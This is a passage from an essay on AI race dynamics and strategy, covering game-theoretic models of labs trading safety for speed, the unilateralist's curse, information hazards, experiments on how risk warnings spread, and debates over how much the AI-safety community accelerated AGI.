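Suppose two teams have *e* = 1 and *µ* = 1.5, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. A team that lowers its safety, *s*, by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.01 ÷ 1.5, or about 0.0067. A win is worth *s*, so the team gains 0.0067 × *s*. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases disaster is now 0.01 more likely, so it loses 0.005. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* is 0.75. Both teams settle there, and the risk of disaster is 25 percent.

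Both teams would do better if they agreed to be completely safe. Each would still win half the time, and its expected payoff would be 0.5. With safety at 0.75, the payoff is only 0.375, according to a formula in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the model. Neither team can fix this alone, because a team that becomes more careful by itself loses more often.

The researchers were surprised by what happened when the teams knew more. These are the risks of disaster that follow from their formulas when *µ* is 1.5:

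| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

When all the capabilities are public, the leader's safety is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. If two bitter rivals are only 0.1 apart, the leader can choose a safety level of just 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90 percent. Teams that don't know they are so close have no reason to cut safety that far. The danger is always lowest when no team knows any team's capabilities, though it doesn't rise with every extra piece of information, as the second row shows.

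That result is awkward for anyone who wants governments to monitor each other's AI projects. But the teams in the model can't make agreements, so they can use information only to decide how many safety precautions to skip. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes later work by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms choose how fast to advance when a disaster could strike both. Hidden capabilities make it harder for those firms to keep to a slower pace. A country that has promised to slow down will likewise want to know whether its rival is slowing down.

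Fudenberg and Koh also find that the firms can go on racing forever if the risk of disaster is low, but not if it is high. If governments are at all similar, officials who accept the claim about AI's power but think the danger is small will keep racing in situations where they would look for a way to stop if they took the danger seriously.

The older model generously assumes that a team can make its AI completely safe if it is willing to go slowly enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky would say that nobody knows how to do that at any speed. The model also has a single moment of choice and a single winner. The real race may include more teams than any row of the table. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most had no hope of winning, but the paper points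 out that people prepared to ignore safety might build AGI first.

### Can talk of a race start one?

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that the language of a race is dangerous even if nobody is racing. People who think they are in a race have less patience for discussing safety, and each side's talk of one can convince the other to start racing. A real race would also bring the dangers of neglected precautions and military conflict, and the winner might hold far too much power. Ó hÉigeartaigh now calls the idea of a US–China race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could come true because people believe it.

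There is some evidence, though not much, of the effect that Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh predicted. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy, was at a conference in Shanghai when the American AI Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant told her that the plan's first line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a laboratory game in which pairs of people raced each other and chose between safe development and unsafe development, which was faster and paid better. They often chose the unsafe option, even when the risk to themselves could be as high as 90 percent. People who were behind chose it more than people who were ahead, and when both players in a pair had chosen it, they tended to keep choosing it. A player in a game has much less to lose than a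 government, but politicians who keep telling a country that it is falling behind may be making unsafe development more likely.

Officials who assume that Beijing must want AGI because Silicon Valley does could be repeating an American mistake from the Cold War. In the 1950s, American analysts expected the Soviet Union to build a huge force of long-range bombers and missiles, because that is what they would have done. The United States rushed to close gaps that did not exist. Pethokoukis recounts that Soviet planners were thinking about another invasion from Western Europe and put their effort into shorter-range weapons.

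The race between countries may have begun as a fiction, but it may already be becoming real. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) sees two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and the other between the two superpowers, and little sign of an arms control agreement. The blogger henryaj thinks American companies may have set off the race by rapidly scaling up language models to stay ahead of China.

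### The case for a lead

None of this shows that it would be safe to let China win. If superintelligence could keep a government in power forever, it would matter a great deal whether that government answered to voters. Armstrong and colleagues' model leaves this out. Its teams may fear each other's success, but they differ only in capability, and a working AI benefits the world equally whichever team builds it.

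The model partly supports the competitive view, since a leader with a bigger lead can put more effort into safety. Holden Karnofsky fears that people will care too much about competition and too little about caution, but he concedes in Cold Takes' *How to make the best of the most important century?* that a cautious person might also want to move fast now, so that one country gets far enough ahead to take its time later.

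But how a country gets its lead also matters. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3 and enmity is 0.5. Its safety is 0.6, and the risk of disaster is 40 percent. If it extends its lead to 0.45 and nothing else changes, the risk falls to 10 percent. If the measures that extended the lead also make the rivals hate each other, raising enmity to 1, the risk rises to 55 percent, which is worse than at the start. Chip controls could plausibly have either effect, and nobody has a way to measure enmity.

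The American lead also has to be real. China's best model with downloadable weights, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public American models in early December 2026, by Sebastian Raschka's estimate in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Three months is not long to solve a problem that researchers have failed to solve for two decades. Theft could shorten the lead further. *America's Superintelligence Project*, which draws on a year of research into how to protect such a project, describes the leading American laboratories as "almost certainly CCP-penetrated" already.

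Finally, the leader has to be willing to slow down when the time comes. A government that won public support by promising to beat China may find this very difficult, particularly if it can't be sure how far ahead it is. Pethokoukis opposes an open-ended pause and wants American companies to keep developing AI, but he also wants Washington to begin talking to Beijing now about what each would do if AGI arrived. henryaj would prefer an American lead to a Chinese one, but would prefer an agreement between the two countries to a lead by either.

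## Why do claims about AI's power spread without the claims about its danger?

Company founders, investors and government officials wanted powerful AI for different reasons. Many of them accepted the argument that it would transform the world but did not conclude that people should build it slowly. One explanation is that they never properly heard the arguments about its danger.

### The half-heard message

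Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the foundation Open Philanthropy, suggested in *Spreading messages to help with the most important century* (Cold Takes, 2023) that AI's power is easier to understand than its danger. He imagines someone who wants a friend to care about the risks of AI. The friend won't worry about careless development without first believing that AI could be very powerful, so the conversation has to start there. But the friend leaves convinced only that AI matters enormously, decides that people or countries he likes must build it first, and sets out to help them.

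The friend has taken up what Karnofsky calls the competition frame, in which the concern is whether the right or the wrong people will build powerful AI first. In the caution frame, the concern is that a hurried or careless project could make everybody lose. These concerns often lead people to want opposite things. Someone worried about competition might invest in a trusted company and favour a hard line towards foreign rivals, while someone worried about carelessness might discourage that investment and try to build trust between the rival governments.

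Karnofsky takes both frames seriously, but he expects people to prefer competition for bad reasons, several of which he listed in an earlier post on Cold Takes. People find helping the good side win more stirring than preventing an impersonal disaster, and they are too sure which side is good. Speeding up a favourite company's research is also "lucrative, exciting" work, and a rival is easier to fear than a machine that sounds like something out of *The Terminator*. He worries most about national security officials, because they think much more about staying ahead of other countries than about dangers that threaten every country.

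A warning that AI could endanger the world can make people want to build it, because the warning also implies that AI is powerful. A government that hears only that AI is dangerous may treat it like a bomb, which mainly threatens the people it is aimed at, and want its own. The warning gives that government a reason to hold back only if its officials understand that the builders could lose control of AI and be harmed themselves.

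Karnofsky wrote that he had seen something like this story happen "in multiple significant instances", but that he shouldn't give examples. He ran a foundation that funded much of the work on AI safety, so he probably knew of real cases. But nobody else can check whether the people involved had missed the danger or had understood it and disagreed.

The public record only partly supports his explanation. The explanation fits the US commissioners who asked Congress to race to AGI without also asking for a way to control it. It doesn't fit Shane Legg of DeepMind or Sam Altman of OpenAI, who had both written about the danger before they started their companies.

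### The builder's gain and everybody's loss

A person who fully understands the danger of AI may still stand to gain a lot from building it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a founder will make $1 billion from a project that adds one percentage point to the chance that everyone dies. Many people would accept that added risk to their own life for a billion dollars. Across eight billion people, though, it comes to 80 million deaths on average, and hardly any of the people put at risk will get a share of the money.

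Economists call this sort of harm an externality, because it falls on people outside the deal. Pollution is the usual example, but a factory owner can live away from his pollution, while the founder can't move away from the danger. If he thought the risk was 50 percent, selfishness would probably stop him. The incentive therefore has the most effect on people who think the risk is small, and it gives everyone in the business a motive to think so. They have no similar motive to doubt that AI will be powerful, since the prospect of powerful AI makes their shares valuable.

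By contrast, a founder who abandons the project loses the whole billion, while other people get nearly all of the extra safety. If somebody else takes his place, he may not have made anyone safer.

Money doesn't explain everything, because Altman, Legg, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei have all kept saying that AI could be catastrophic, even though people with AI companies have a financial reason to deny it. Marc Andreessen, who invests in such companies, does deny it. The other four rejected or postponed restraint, which would have meant losing their companies, but saying that AI is dangerous did them much less harm. Incentives explain this pattern better than Karnofsky's story does.

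Money makes it harder to explain the young Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had no company or shares and still wanted the Singularity after accepting that it might kill everyone. Prestige and excitement may have tempted him, but he also had an argument, which he later decided was wrong.

### It takes only one reader

Suppose 20 people with the talent and connections to start an AI company read a warning about superintelligence, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of deciding to build it. The chance that at least one of them decides to build it is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent. A new AI company could therefore follow even if the warning worked on 19 of the 20 readers.

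This is an example of the unilateralist's curse, which Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg describe in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). They consider several people, any one of whom could take an action that would affect everybody. All of them want what is best for the world, and each makes an honest but imperfect estimate of whether the action would help. If it would do harm, most of them will see that, but the most optimistic person may not and will go ahead. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

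If each person has a probability *p* of wrongly thinking the action good, the chance that at least one of *N* people does it is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

In one of their examples, the harm an action would do is about as large as the typical error in a person's estimate of its value. Each person has about a 16 percent chance of mistaking the action for a good idea. The chance that somebody acts is about 50 percent with four people and 97 percent with 20, even though everyone means well and nobody is more biased than anyone else.

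Bostrom and colleagues mention a case that resembles the history of AI. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could start a chain reaction and cause an enormous explosion. He vowed to tell nobody, and other physicists may have made the same choice. When war broke out, he decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's own bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and left the Manhattan Project. Altman's reason for starting OpenAI, that somebody other than Google should build AI first, resembles Rotblat's reason for telling his colleagues.

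The 64 percent figure holds only if the readers decide independently, and people who read the same forums and go to the same parties probably don't. If the 20 readers thought so much alike that either all or none of them would build, there would be only a 5 percent chance of anyone building, but that would mean 20 new companies. The average is one new company in both cases, but shared opinions make a race less likely and increase the number of companies in it if it happens.

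Decisions can also be linked because one person's choice provokes another's. Suppose the readers decide in turn, and each has a 5 percent chance of starting a company until somebody does, then a 20 percent chance after that. The chance of at least one company is still 64 percent, but the average number of companies rises from one to about two. This is closer to what happened, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all grew partly out of distrust of an existing company.

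By the same arithmetic, a pause can easily fail. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the curse also applies when any one member of a group can block something that needs everyone's cooperation. If 20 companies must all stop and each has an independent 5 percent chance of refusing, the pause has a 64 percent chance of failing.

People who know about the curse can partly correct for it. Someone who finds that he alone wants to go ahead can take into account that his estimate of the benefit is probably the highest in the group. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, in a version of the model with four people, each should act only if the benefit looks at least as large as the typical error in their estimates. In the example above, that rule would cut the chance of a harmful action from about 50 percent to about 9 percent. The group could also vote. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to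 suspend research on combining DNA from different organisms until they had discussed its safety, and the moratorium held until they settled on guidelines the next year.

Legg had a good opportunity to make this correction, because Yudkowsky had told him in public that waiting was better. But Legg could have replied that the optimist is sometimes right. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to the paper, mainly argues that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whom most of their contemporaries would have stopped. Bostrom and colleagues had already conceded this, but suggested that people may remember the successes better, and that people may once have deferred far too much to authority, so that a little recklessness did good. Their mathematics can't settle whether building AI is a mistake. If it is a good idea, having 20 possible builders is an advantage,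 because it makes it more likely that somebody will do it.

It is also harder for one person to act than the model assumes. Nobody can build a superintelligence alone, and Legg and Hassabis needed money before they could start. But the curse applies to investors too, because DeepMind needed to convince only a few rich people that AGI was a sensible investment.

The effect of the warnings is hard to judge because the readers who started AI companies are famous, while most of those who read the same books and decided against it are unknown. Someone who looks only at the founders will conclude that warnings about AI make people want to build it, even if the warnings put off nearly everyone who read them. Because each reader could decide independently whether to build AI, the few who went ahead could still have determined what happened.

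### Drawing attention to a danger

Bostrom had considered whether warnings might do harm well before he published *Superintelligence*. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information which may cause harm or help somebody to cause it. He distinguishes six ways in which people pass on such information:

- A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the blueprint of a nuclear weapon.
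- An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which a capable person can develop without the details. Simply showing that something is possible can be enough.
- An attention hazard comes from pointing out an idea that is already public, so that more people notice how promising it is.
- A template hazard comes from giving people something to imitate, such as a bad role model or a rival firm's way of organising itself.
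- A signalling hazard comes from what a statement suggests about the person who makes it. Good researchers may avoid an important subject because cranks like it.
- An evocation hazard comes from the way someone presents information, since a vivid description can stir feelings that a dry one does not.

The attention hazard is the most relevant to AI. *Superintelligence* contained no instructions for building a superintelligence, and Good had published the basic idea in 1965. But people can pursue only a few of the ideas they read about, and the book drew ambitious readers' attention to the one that might matter most. The signalling hazard may have helped to separate claims about AI's power from claims about its danger. Once AI products were making money, executives could talk about AI's power without embarrassment, but they could still sound like cranks if they talked about machines taking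 over.

People who worry about attention hazards often cite a message from Ayman al-Zawahiri, then one of al-Qaeda's leaders, to the head of its military committee. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida’s Anthrax Program* quotes the message and dates it to 15 April 1999. Al-Zawahiri wrote that al-Qaeda had noticed biological weapons only after "the enemy drew our attention to them" with constant worrying about how easy they were to make. Al-Qaeda started a small programme the following month.

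The quotation is probably genuine. The journalist Alan Cullison bought a computer in Kabul that held the message, and published the text in the Atlantic in 2004. According to Fox News' *Computer Reveals Al Qaeda Files*, the Wall Street Journal paid a looter $1,100 for the machine, and US officials confirmed that its files were authentic.

Al-Zawahiri may have been wrong about where al-Qaeda's interest came from. Former CIA director George Tenet thought it began after the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Al-Zawahiri might have been thinking of William Cohen, the US defense secretary, who appeared on television with a bag of sugar in November 1997 and said that the same amount of anthrax could kill half of Washington. Both explanations could be true, since the attack could have frightened American officials into giving warnings that al-Qaeda then noticed.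 The warnings also made such weapons seem easier to make than they were. Al-Qaeda's first scientist never managed to obtain a dangerous strain, and the group abandoned its laboratory in 2001.

The memo is good evidence that a warning can interest the wrong person, but it is a poor model of what happened with AI. Al-Zawahiri wanted the weapon because it was dangerous, so he accepted the whole warning. AI founders want what the technology can do and don't want it to kill anyone. For them the danger is a side effect that they can hope to avoid or persuade themselves is small.

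Bostrom admitted in 2011 that studying threats to human survival might do more harm than good, though he liked to believe that on balance it helped. He also thought silence was risky, because an enemy who notices that someone is hiding an idea may conclude that it is valuable. Peter Wright's rather dull book *Spycatcher* became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

### When alarm grows in the telling

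In experiments where people pass a message along a chain, as in the children's game of telephone, psychologists have often found that people keep the claims about danger. This suggests that such claims are not generally harder to pass on.

*The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier, 2015) describes an experiment with 15 chains of about ten people. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six articles about the benefits and harms of triclosan, a controversial antibacterial chemical. That person then discussed it freely with the second person, who discussed it with the third, and so on. The researchers recorded the conversations and tracked 61 pieces of information.

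Most of the facts disappeared as people passed the message on. In one typical chain, the first speaker mentioned 30 pieces of information, of which 13 reached the next conversation and three reached the last, all three distorted. Reassuring statements disappeared faster than worrying ones, so the proportion of worrying statements grew.

Robert Jagiello and Thomas Hills found much the same with written messages in *Bad News Has Wings* (2018). They had 154 people pass messages from person to person about either nuclear energy, which many people dread, or food additives, which worry them less. The original articles on both topics were evenly balanced, but about 74 percent of the statements participants passed on about nuclear energy were negative, compared with 65 percent of those about additives. Only the messages about nuclear energy became clearly more negative along the chain. When people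 halfway along also read the original articles, they got more of the facts right, but their messages were about as negative.

Warnings can also make people more afraid of AI. *Media amplification, model source cues, and expectancy violation in public acceptance* (2026) reports an experiment on health advice from chatbots, in which media coverage that stressed the risks made people see generative AI as riskier. The danger in that experiment was mostly bad advice, which is easier to picture than a machine that takes over. Still, these results make it hard to believe that people generally forget warnings about AI's danger while remembering claims about its power.

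### Why alarm doesn't lead to restraint

Karnofsky's story and the experiments are easier to reconcile if we separate a feeling of alarm from an argument about what is alarming. In the triclosan chains, people stayed worried but came to worry about different things. People in one chain ended up talking about breastfeeding, in another about environmental damage, and in another about protests by Greenpeace. Listeners responded more to how worried the speaker sounded than to the facts.

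The argument for restraint depends on facts that can be lost in retelling. After the first two conversations, each piece of information in the triclosan chains had roughly a 20 percent chance of disappearing at each retelling. At that rate, a simple claim such as "AI will be very powerful" has a 33 percent chance of surviving five retellings. An argument with three separate steps has only about a 4 percent chance of surviving whole, if people forget the steps independently. The argument for restraint can therefore disappear more often even if nobody prefers claims about power to claims about danger.

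A listener might come away believing that AI is powerful and that there is something to fear. Someone in Washington who already fears China can easily assume that the threat is China. Andreessen, for example, wrote that Chinese dominance was the greatest risk of AI. The fear can therefore shift from AI itself to a rival, and it then becomes a reason to speed up AI development rather than slow it down.

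It also matters who is listening. Moussaïd and colleagues found that speakers bent the message towards what they already thought. Worried people tended to leave out the reassuring parts, and relaxed people tended to leave out the alarming ones. The researchers estimated that a listener moves about 45 percent of the way from their own opinion to the message they hear:

new worry = old worry + 0.45 × (message − old worry).

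Suppose that engineers at an AI company start with a worry of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and one of them reads an alarming book whose message rates 1. His worry rises to 0.56. If he passes on that much alarm, the next engineer reaches 0.36, the one after that 0.27 and the fourth 0.23. The warning has almost no effect by the fourth person, even though each of them became more worried after hearing it. In a group that starts at 0.8, a reassuring message would fade in the same way. In Moussaïd and colleagues' own, more complicated simulations, groups that leaned one way often became more extreme.

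The people in the real triclosan experiment were already fairly worried at the start, at around 0.65, which may be why their alarm grew. Many people in Silicon Valley like technology and expect it to go well, so a warning could easily weaken there while it grew stronger among the general public. Expertise might have a similar effect. Jagiello and Hills found that people who said they already knew a lot about a subject changed their opinions less when they read negative messages about it. AI engineers know a lot about AI, though not necessarily about what a superintelligence would do.

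The biggest difference may be that nobody in the triclosan chains had to give anything up. In *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain ‘Danger’ in network experiments*, Shirado, Crawford and Christakis (2020) charged players for acting on a warning. Each player started with $2 and was told that a disaster might strike at any moment. Players could pay $1 to escape, but those who stayed would lose everything if the disaster came. Survivors also earned ten cents for each other player who had made the right choice, so players had a reason to be truthful. Each group had between 10 and 60 people, one of whom knew whether the disaster was coming. Players could send their neighbours only two signals, "safe" or "danger".

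In an experiment with 2,480 players in 108 groups, "safe" signals spread faster than "danger" signals whether or not they were true. In most kinds of network, fewer players escaped a real disaster than when people played alone. A warning affected the person who received it more than a reassurance did, but players sent many more reassurances. Some explained afterwards that they had taken no news as good news and told their neighbours that all was well. Groups did make fewer needless escapes than people playing alone.

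Most of the general public can worry about AI without losing their jobs, which puts them in roughly the same position as the people discussing triclosan. Founders and AI researchers are closer to the players in Shirado and colleagues' study. Taking the warning seriously might end their careers, and colleagues who have already decided to stay will often tell them that things are fine. We should therefore expect the claim that AI is dangerous to spread widely but to have the least effect on the people who could act on it.

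Experience can change this. *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger* describes a later version of the game in which people played several rounds. When a disaster was coming, false reassurances spread further than true warnings in the first round, but true warnings spread further in later rounds. People might learn from smaller AI accidents in the same way. But if Yudkowsky is right about superintelligence, nobody would survive the worst disaster to learn from it.

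These comparisons are suggestive at best, since a player risked two dollars and the triclosan chains began with balanced articles rather than a warning. Researchers could run a direct test by passing Joe Carlsmith's version of the argument along chains of AI engineers and chains of other people, then recording which steps survived in each.

### People who heard the whole argument

Some people heard the danger claim in full and thought it was wrong. The founders of Mechanize and the philosopher Nick Land, for example, answered the AI risk writers with their own arguments. The explanations so far don't cover these cases, because they treat the loss of caution as a failure of memory, motive or luck.

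Disagreement is also common among people who study the danger professionally. Karnofsky cites an informal survey of about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI. Their estimates of the chance that AI with the wrong aims would drastically damage the future ranged from below 5 percent to above 95 percent. Karnofsky notes that people who expect the problem to be easy often favour competition. This is consistent, because if AI will reliably do what its owner wants, it matters a great deal who the owner is. Even if their optimism proves mistaken, it would be wrong to say that they left out the caution through carelessness.

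One can often tell the explanations apart. Someone who missed the warning should be unable to explain why a builder might lose control of AI, and should become more cautious after hearing the reason. Someone who rejected the warning can explain it and say what is wrong with it. If money is responsible, a person's estimate of the risk should fall after he joins an AI company or buys shares in one. The explanations can overlap, since a person with a good argument may also have a financial reason to find it convincing.

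By these tests, some officials and investors, who seldom discuss how anyone would control the systems they want, may plausibly have heard the claims about AI's power but not those about its danger. This explains very little about the founders of the leading companies. Legg understood the danger claim well in 2008, but he thought that a group that waited for a solution would lose to one that didn't. A clearer account of the danger would probably not have stopped him. He would have needed some reason to believe that the other groups would wait too.

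## How much did people worried about AI speed it up?

If nobody had written about the dangers of superintelligence, powerful AI might be years further off, or it might be coming at almost the same time. Few people dispute that the safety community helped start DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, but people disagree about what everyone else would have done without those companies.

### The case for a large effect

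Oliver Habryka of LessWrong came to fear that much of his own work had done harm. In January 2023 he and his colleagues decided to close a Berkeley office that 500 or 600 people had used, many of them AI risk researchers. *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (Habryka and Pace, 2023) includes his explanation. He thought the community had played "a pretty substantial role" in founding the three leading AI companies, and he felt that "we had a quite large counterfactual effect on AI timelines", meaning that AGI would now come much sooner than it would have otherwise. He said he would feel better about a world without the three companies, though he was quite uncertain about that.

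The economist Tyler Cowen quoted this passage in the Marginal Revolution post *EA, AI, and the rationality community* (2023). He was more impressed than alarmed, and called the "Doomsters" "de facto the greatest accelerationists".

Habryka noticed that people worried about AI were responsible for a very large share of the progress towards AGI. He took this as a sign that thinking about AGI all day makes people better at building it. Another explanation, which he found somewhat less likely, was that the community attracts clever people who are open to strange ideas and would be good at AI research anyway. If so, some of them might have done the same work even if they had never read about the danger.

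In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Landau-Taylor (2025) goes through the companies one by one. Besides the early investments in DeepMind, he points to a conference held by the Future of Life Institute, where Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety months before they helped found OpenAI. In 2017 Open Philanthropy directed $30 million to OpenAI, and Holden Karnofsky joined its board. Anthropic received $500 million from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was one of effective altruism's biggest donors until his arrest for fraud. From 2015 the movement also invited the heads of AI companies to speak and recruit at its conferences, and its leaders didn't openly criticise the companies until 2022.

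Landau-Taylor says he foresaw this. In 2013 he asked two leaders of the community, one of them the head of MIRI at the time, why a campaign to raise awareness would help when it could inspire people to speed up AI. He recalls that both already knew the objection and agreed this might happen, and that neither argued the benefits would be greater. One LessWrong reader noted that Landau-Taylor had long belonged to the wider rationalist community, which makes it more plausible that he had such conversations, though the account still relies on his memory.

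Émile Torres, a philosopher who writes about human extinction, made the strongest claim in Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024). Torres wrote that "no group has done more to accelerate the race", and thought it plausible that without the doomers "there probably wouldn't be an AGI race right now at all". Torres was more careful about DeepMind, writing that without Yudkowsky's Singularity Summit it might not have got off the ground, "or at least not when it did". If Demis Hassabis had only needed another six months to find funding, the effect would have been much smaller than if DeepMind had never existed. Torres and Landau-Taylor both show that the community was involved at many points, but neither estimates how long AI would have taken without it.

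A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, etc. should shut down* noted that the founders of these companies started them when AGI was almost a taboo subject among researchers, and when anyone who only wanted money had easier ways to make it. This suggests that the founders were hard to replace.

DeepMind's history supports this. In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo recalls that around 2018 and 2019 the company's few language researchers were training characters in game-like worlds to follow instructions. Its leaders doubted that words alone were enough, and they paid little attention to OpenAI's first two GPT models. DeepMind overlooked large language models even though it was founded to build AGI, so an advertising company might have overlooked them for longer.

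### The case for a small effect

Many of the advances that made modern AI possible came from people with motives other than worry about AI. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, entered a neural network in a contest to label photographs. They had trained it on two graphics cards made for video games. It was allowed five guesses for each picture and was wrong about 15 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for the next best entry. The following year, Google bought their company, Facebook opened an AI laboratory, and the Chinese search company Baidu opened an institute for deep learning.

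In 2017 a team at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, mainly as a better way to translate text. In January 2020, almost three years before ChatGPT, Google described a chatbot called Meena but did not release it. None of this work depended on worries about superintelligence. Companies wanted better search, translation and advertising, and gamers were already paying for better chips.

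The falling price of computing is perhaps the best reason to think somebody else would have caught up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that believers in AGI persuaded investors to spend four times as much on training models as they otherwise would have. If the price of computing halves every two years and budgets stay the same, a rival with a quarter of the money can afford the same model four years later. If budgets also double every year, the rival needs only 16 months.

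Ngo uses the price of computing to reject the journalist Karen Hao's claim that only OpenAI could have produced large language models. A commenter on Habryka's announcement took the argument further. The commenter doubted that the community had given AGI research a ten-year head start. Even if it had, the commenter thought, a world without that head start would reach AGI less than four years after ours, because researchers there would already have powerful chips and could catch up quickly.

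The same commenter asked whether Habryka's "quite large" meant more than a decade. Habryka put the chance of that at about 3 percent. He expected that, unless hardware stopped improving, the experiments of 2023 would have become cheap enough within a decade for somebody to try. So Habryka, who wrote the best-known case for a large effect, also thinks the effect has a limit, well short of Torres's world with no race at all.

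### How to estimate a delay

One can put a rough number on a single event by multiplying two guesses: the chance that AI's progress needed the event, and the delay if it hadn't happened. Take the introduction that led Peter Thiel to invest in DeepMind. Suppose there was a 50 percent chance that the founders would have failed to find the money elsewhere, and that AGI would then have come two years later. The expected delay is

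0.5 × 2 years = 1 year.

Both figures are only illustrations, and nobody knows the real ones. The one-year average here represents an even chance of a two-year delay or none, so AGI would not come exactly one year later in either case. Small chances of long delays also matter. Habryka's 3 percent chance of a delay of more than ten years adds at least 0.3 years, or nearly four months, to his average.

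Estimates of how much each event sped up AI can't meaningfully be added together, because some of the effects overlap. Without DeepMind to distrust, Sam Altman and Musk might never have started OpenAI, so a fair estimate for DeepMind already includes part of OpenAI's effect. Adding a separate estimate for OpenAI would count that part twice.

Adding up each company's separate effect can also give a total that is far too small. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic each had a chatbot by the end of 2022. If any of them could have launched the first popular one, removing any one company would have caused little delay, but removing all three might have caused a delay of years.

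Delaying one part of AI development also doesn't always delay AGI. If AGI needs both better algorithms, which would be ready in 2030, and more chips, which won't be ready until 2032, then setting the algorithms back two years makes no difference to when AGI arrives.

Karnofsky made a related point in a 2023 LessWrong exchange about Anthropic. A critic guessed that Anthropic's existence had brought AGI forward by three to five months, mainly because OpenAI had felt pressure to release ChatGPT and GPT-4 sooner. Karnofsky answered that it is "a big leap" to conclude that an earlier product brings AGI forward by the same amount. He thought the leading companies already had enough money to work at nearly full speed between the two releases. The critic expected the effects to grow, not fade, because an earlier product brings in money and talent sooner. Karnofsky is married to one of Anthropic's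 founders, but he did not deny the problem and said he had worried about this kind of acceleration in 2022.

A full account would also have to subtract whatever the community did to slow AI down. MIRI stopped publishing most of its research for fear of helping others build AGI, and some talented people who might have made AI more capable went to work on safety instead.

People's guesses differ partly because they imagine the world without different things:

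| What is missing from the imagined world | Who made the guess | How much later AGI would come |
|---|---|---|
| The safety community's influence | An angry LessWrong commenter | About five years |
| The safety community's influence | The commenter who stressed cheap computing | Less than four years |
| Anthropic | Karnofsky's critic | Three to five months |
| The extra investment that ChatGPT attracted | Habryka | Eight to 16 weeks |
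| ChatGPT | Paul Christiano | One to four weeks |
| Christiano's work at OpenAI, 2017–2020 | Christiano | A few days |

Christiano and the angry commenter could both be right, because his own work could have sped up AI by days while the whole community sped it up by years. The guesses about ChatGPT depend on details that nobody has settled. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano guessed that if the extra investment lasted only a year, it would bring AGI forward by less than a week.

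### Are these companies better than the ones that would have led?

Even if the community did speed AI up, the leading developers may be more careful because of its influence. The commenter who stressed cheap computing thought the world had gained several leading companies that at least claim to consider the danger, "for the price of a few years", and found it hard to call that a bad deal. Another LessWrong user had expected AGI to come from finance or from a company like Facebook that gave no thought to the risk, and credited Yudkowsky with changing this.

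One of Ngo's readers asked what would have happened if everyone worried about extinction had stayed away from AI companies for 15 years. The reader argued that Google, Facebook and Nvidia would have carried on, but more slowly. No chief executive would have told the public that AI might kill everyone, so campaigners would have looked like cranks to politicians. If a theorist had found a way to make AI safe, the companies might have had nobody who cared to use it. This argument has some merit, since Yann LeCun, who doesn't share the fear, led Facebook's AI research for years.

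But Google and Meta are still in the race, and OpenAI and Anthropic have joined it, so the community did not simply replace careless leaders with careful ones. Habryka described Anthropic's plan as relying on its leaders to be better and more careful than other people once AI became dangerous. He said he could judge their character only slightly better than he had judged that of FTX's leaders. Without trust in Anthropic's leaders, he wrote, the company was just "adding another player to an AI arms race".

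Worried founders don't always make a company frank about the danger. DeepMind's founders had feared extinction from AI for years, but for a time the company discouraged its staff from discussing it. Someone who worked in communications and policy there from 2018 said in a comment to Ngo that researchers who were asked about the risk of extinction were supposed to answer that such alarmism came from science fiction and that DeepMind's AI would be "safe by design". Changing this took months of argument inside the company. The former employee blamed middle managers, not the founders, and said that things improved as more safety researchers arrived.

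Comparing better leadership with lost time requires an estimate of how much a year of preparation reduces risk. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each extra year lowers the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, and that careful leaders lower it by five. The community then did more good than harm if it brought AGI forward by less than five years. If the additional competitors raised the risk by three points, that limit falls to two years.

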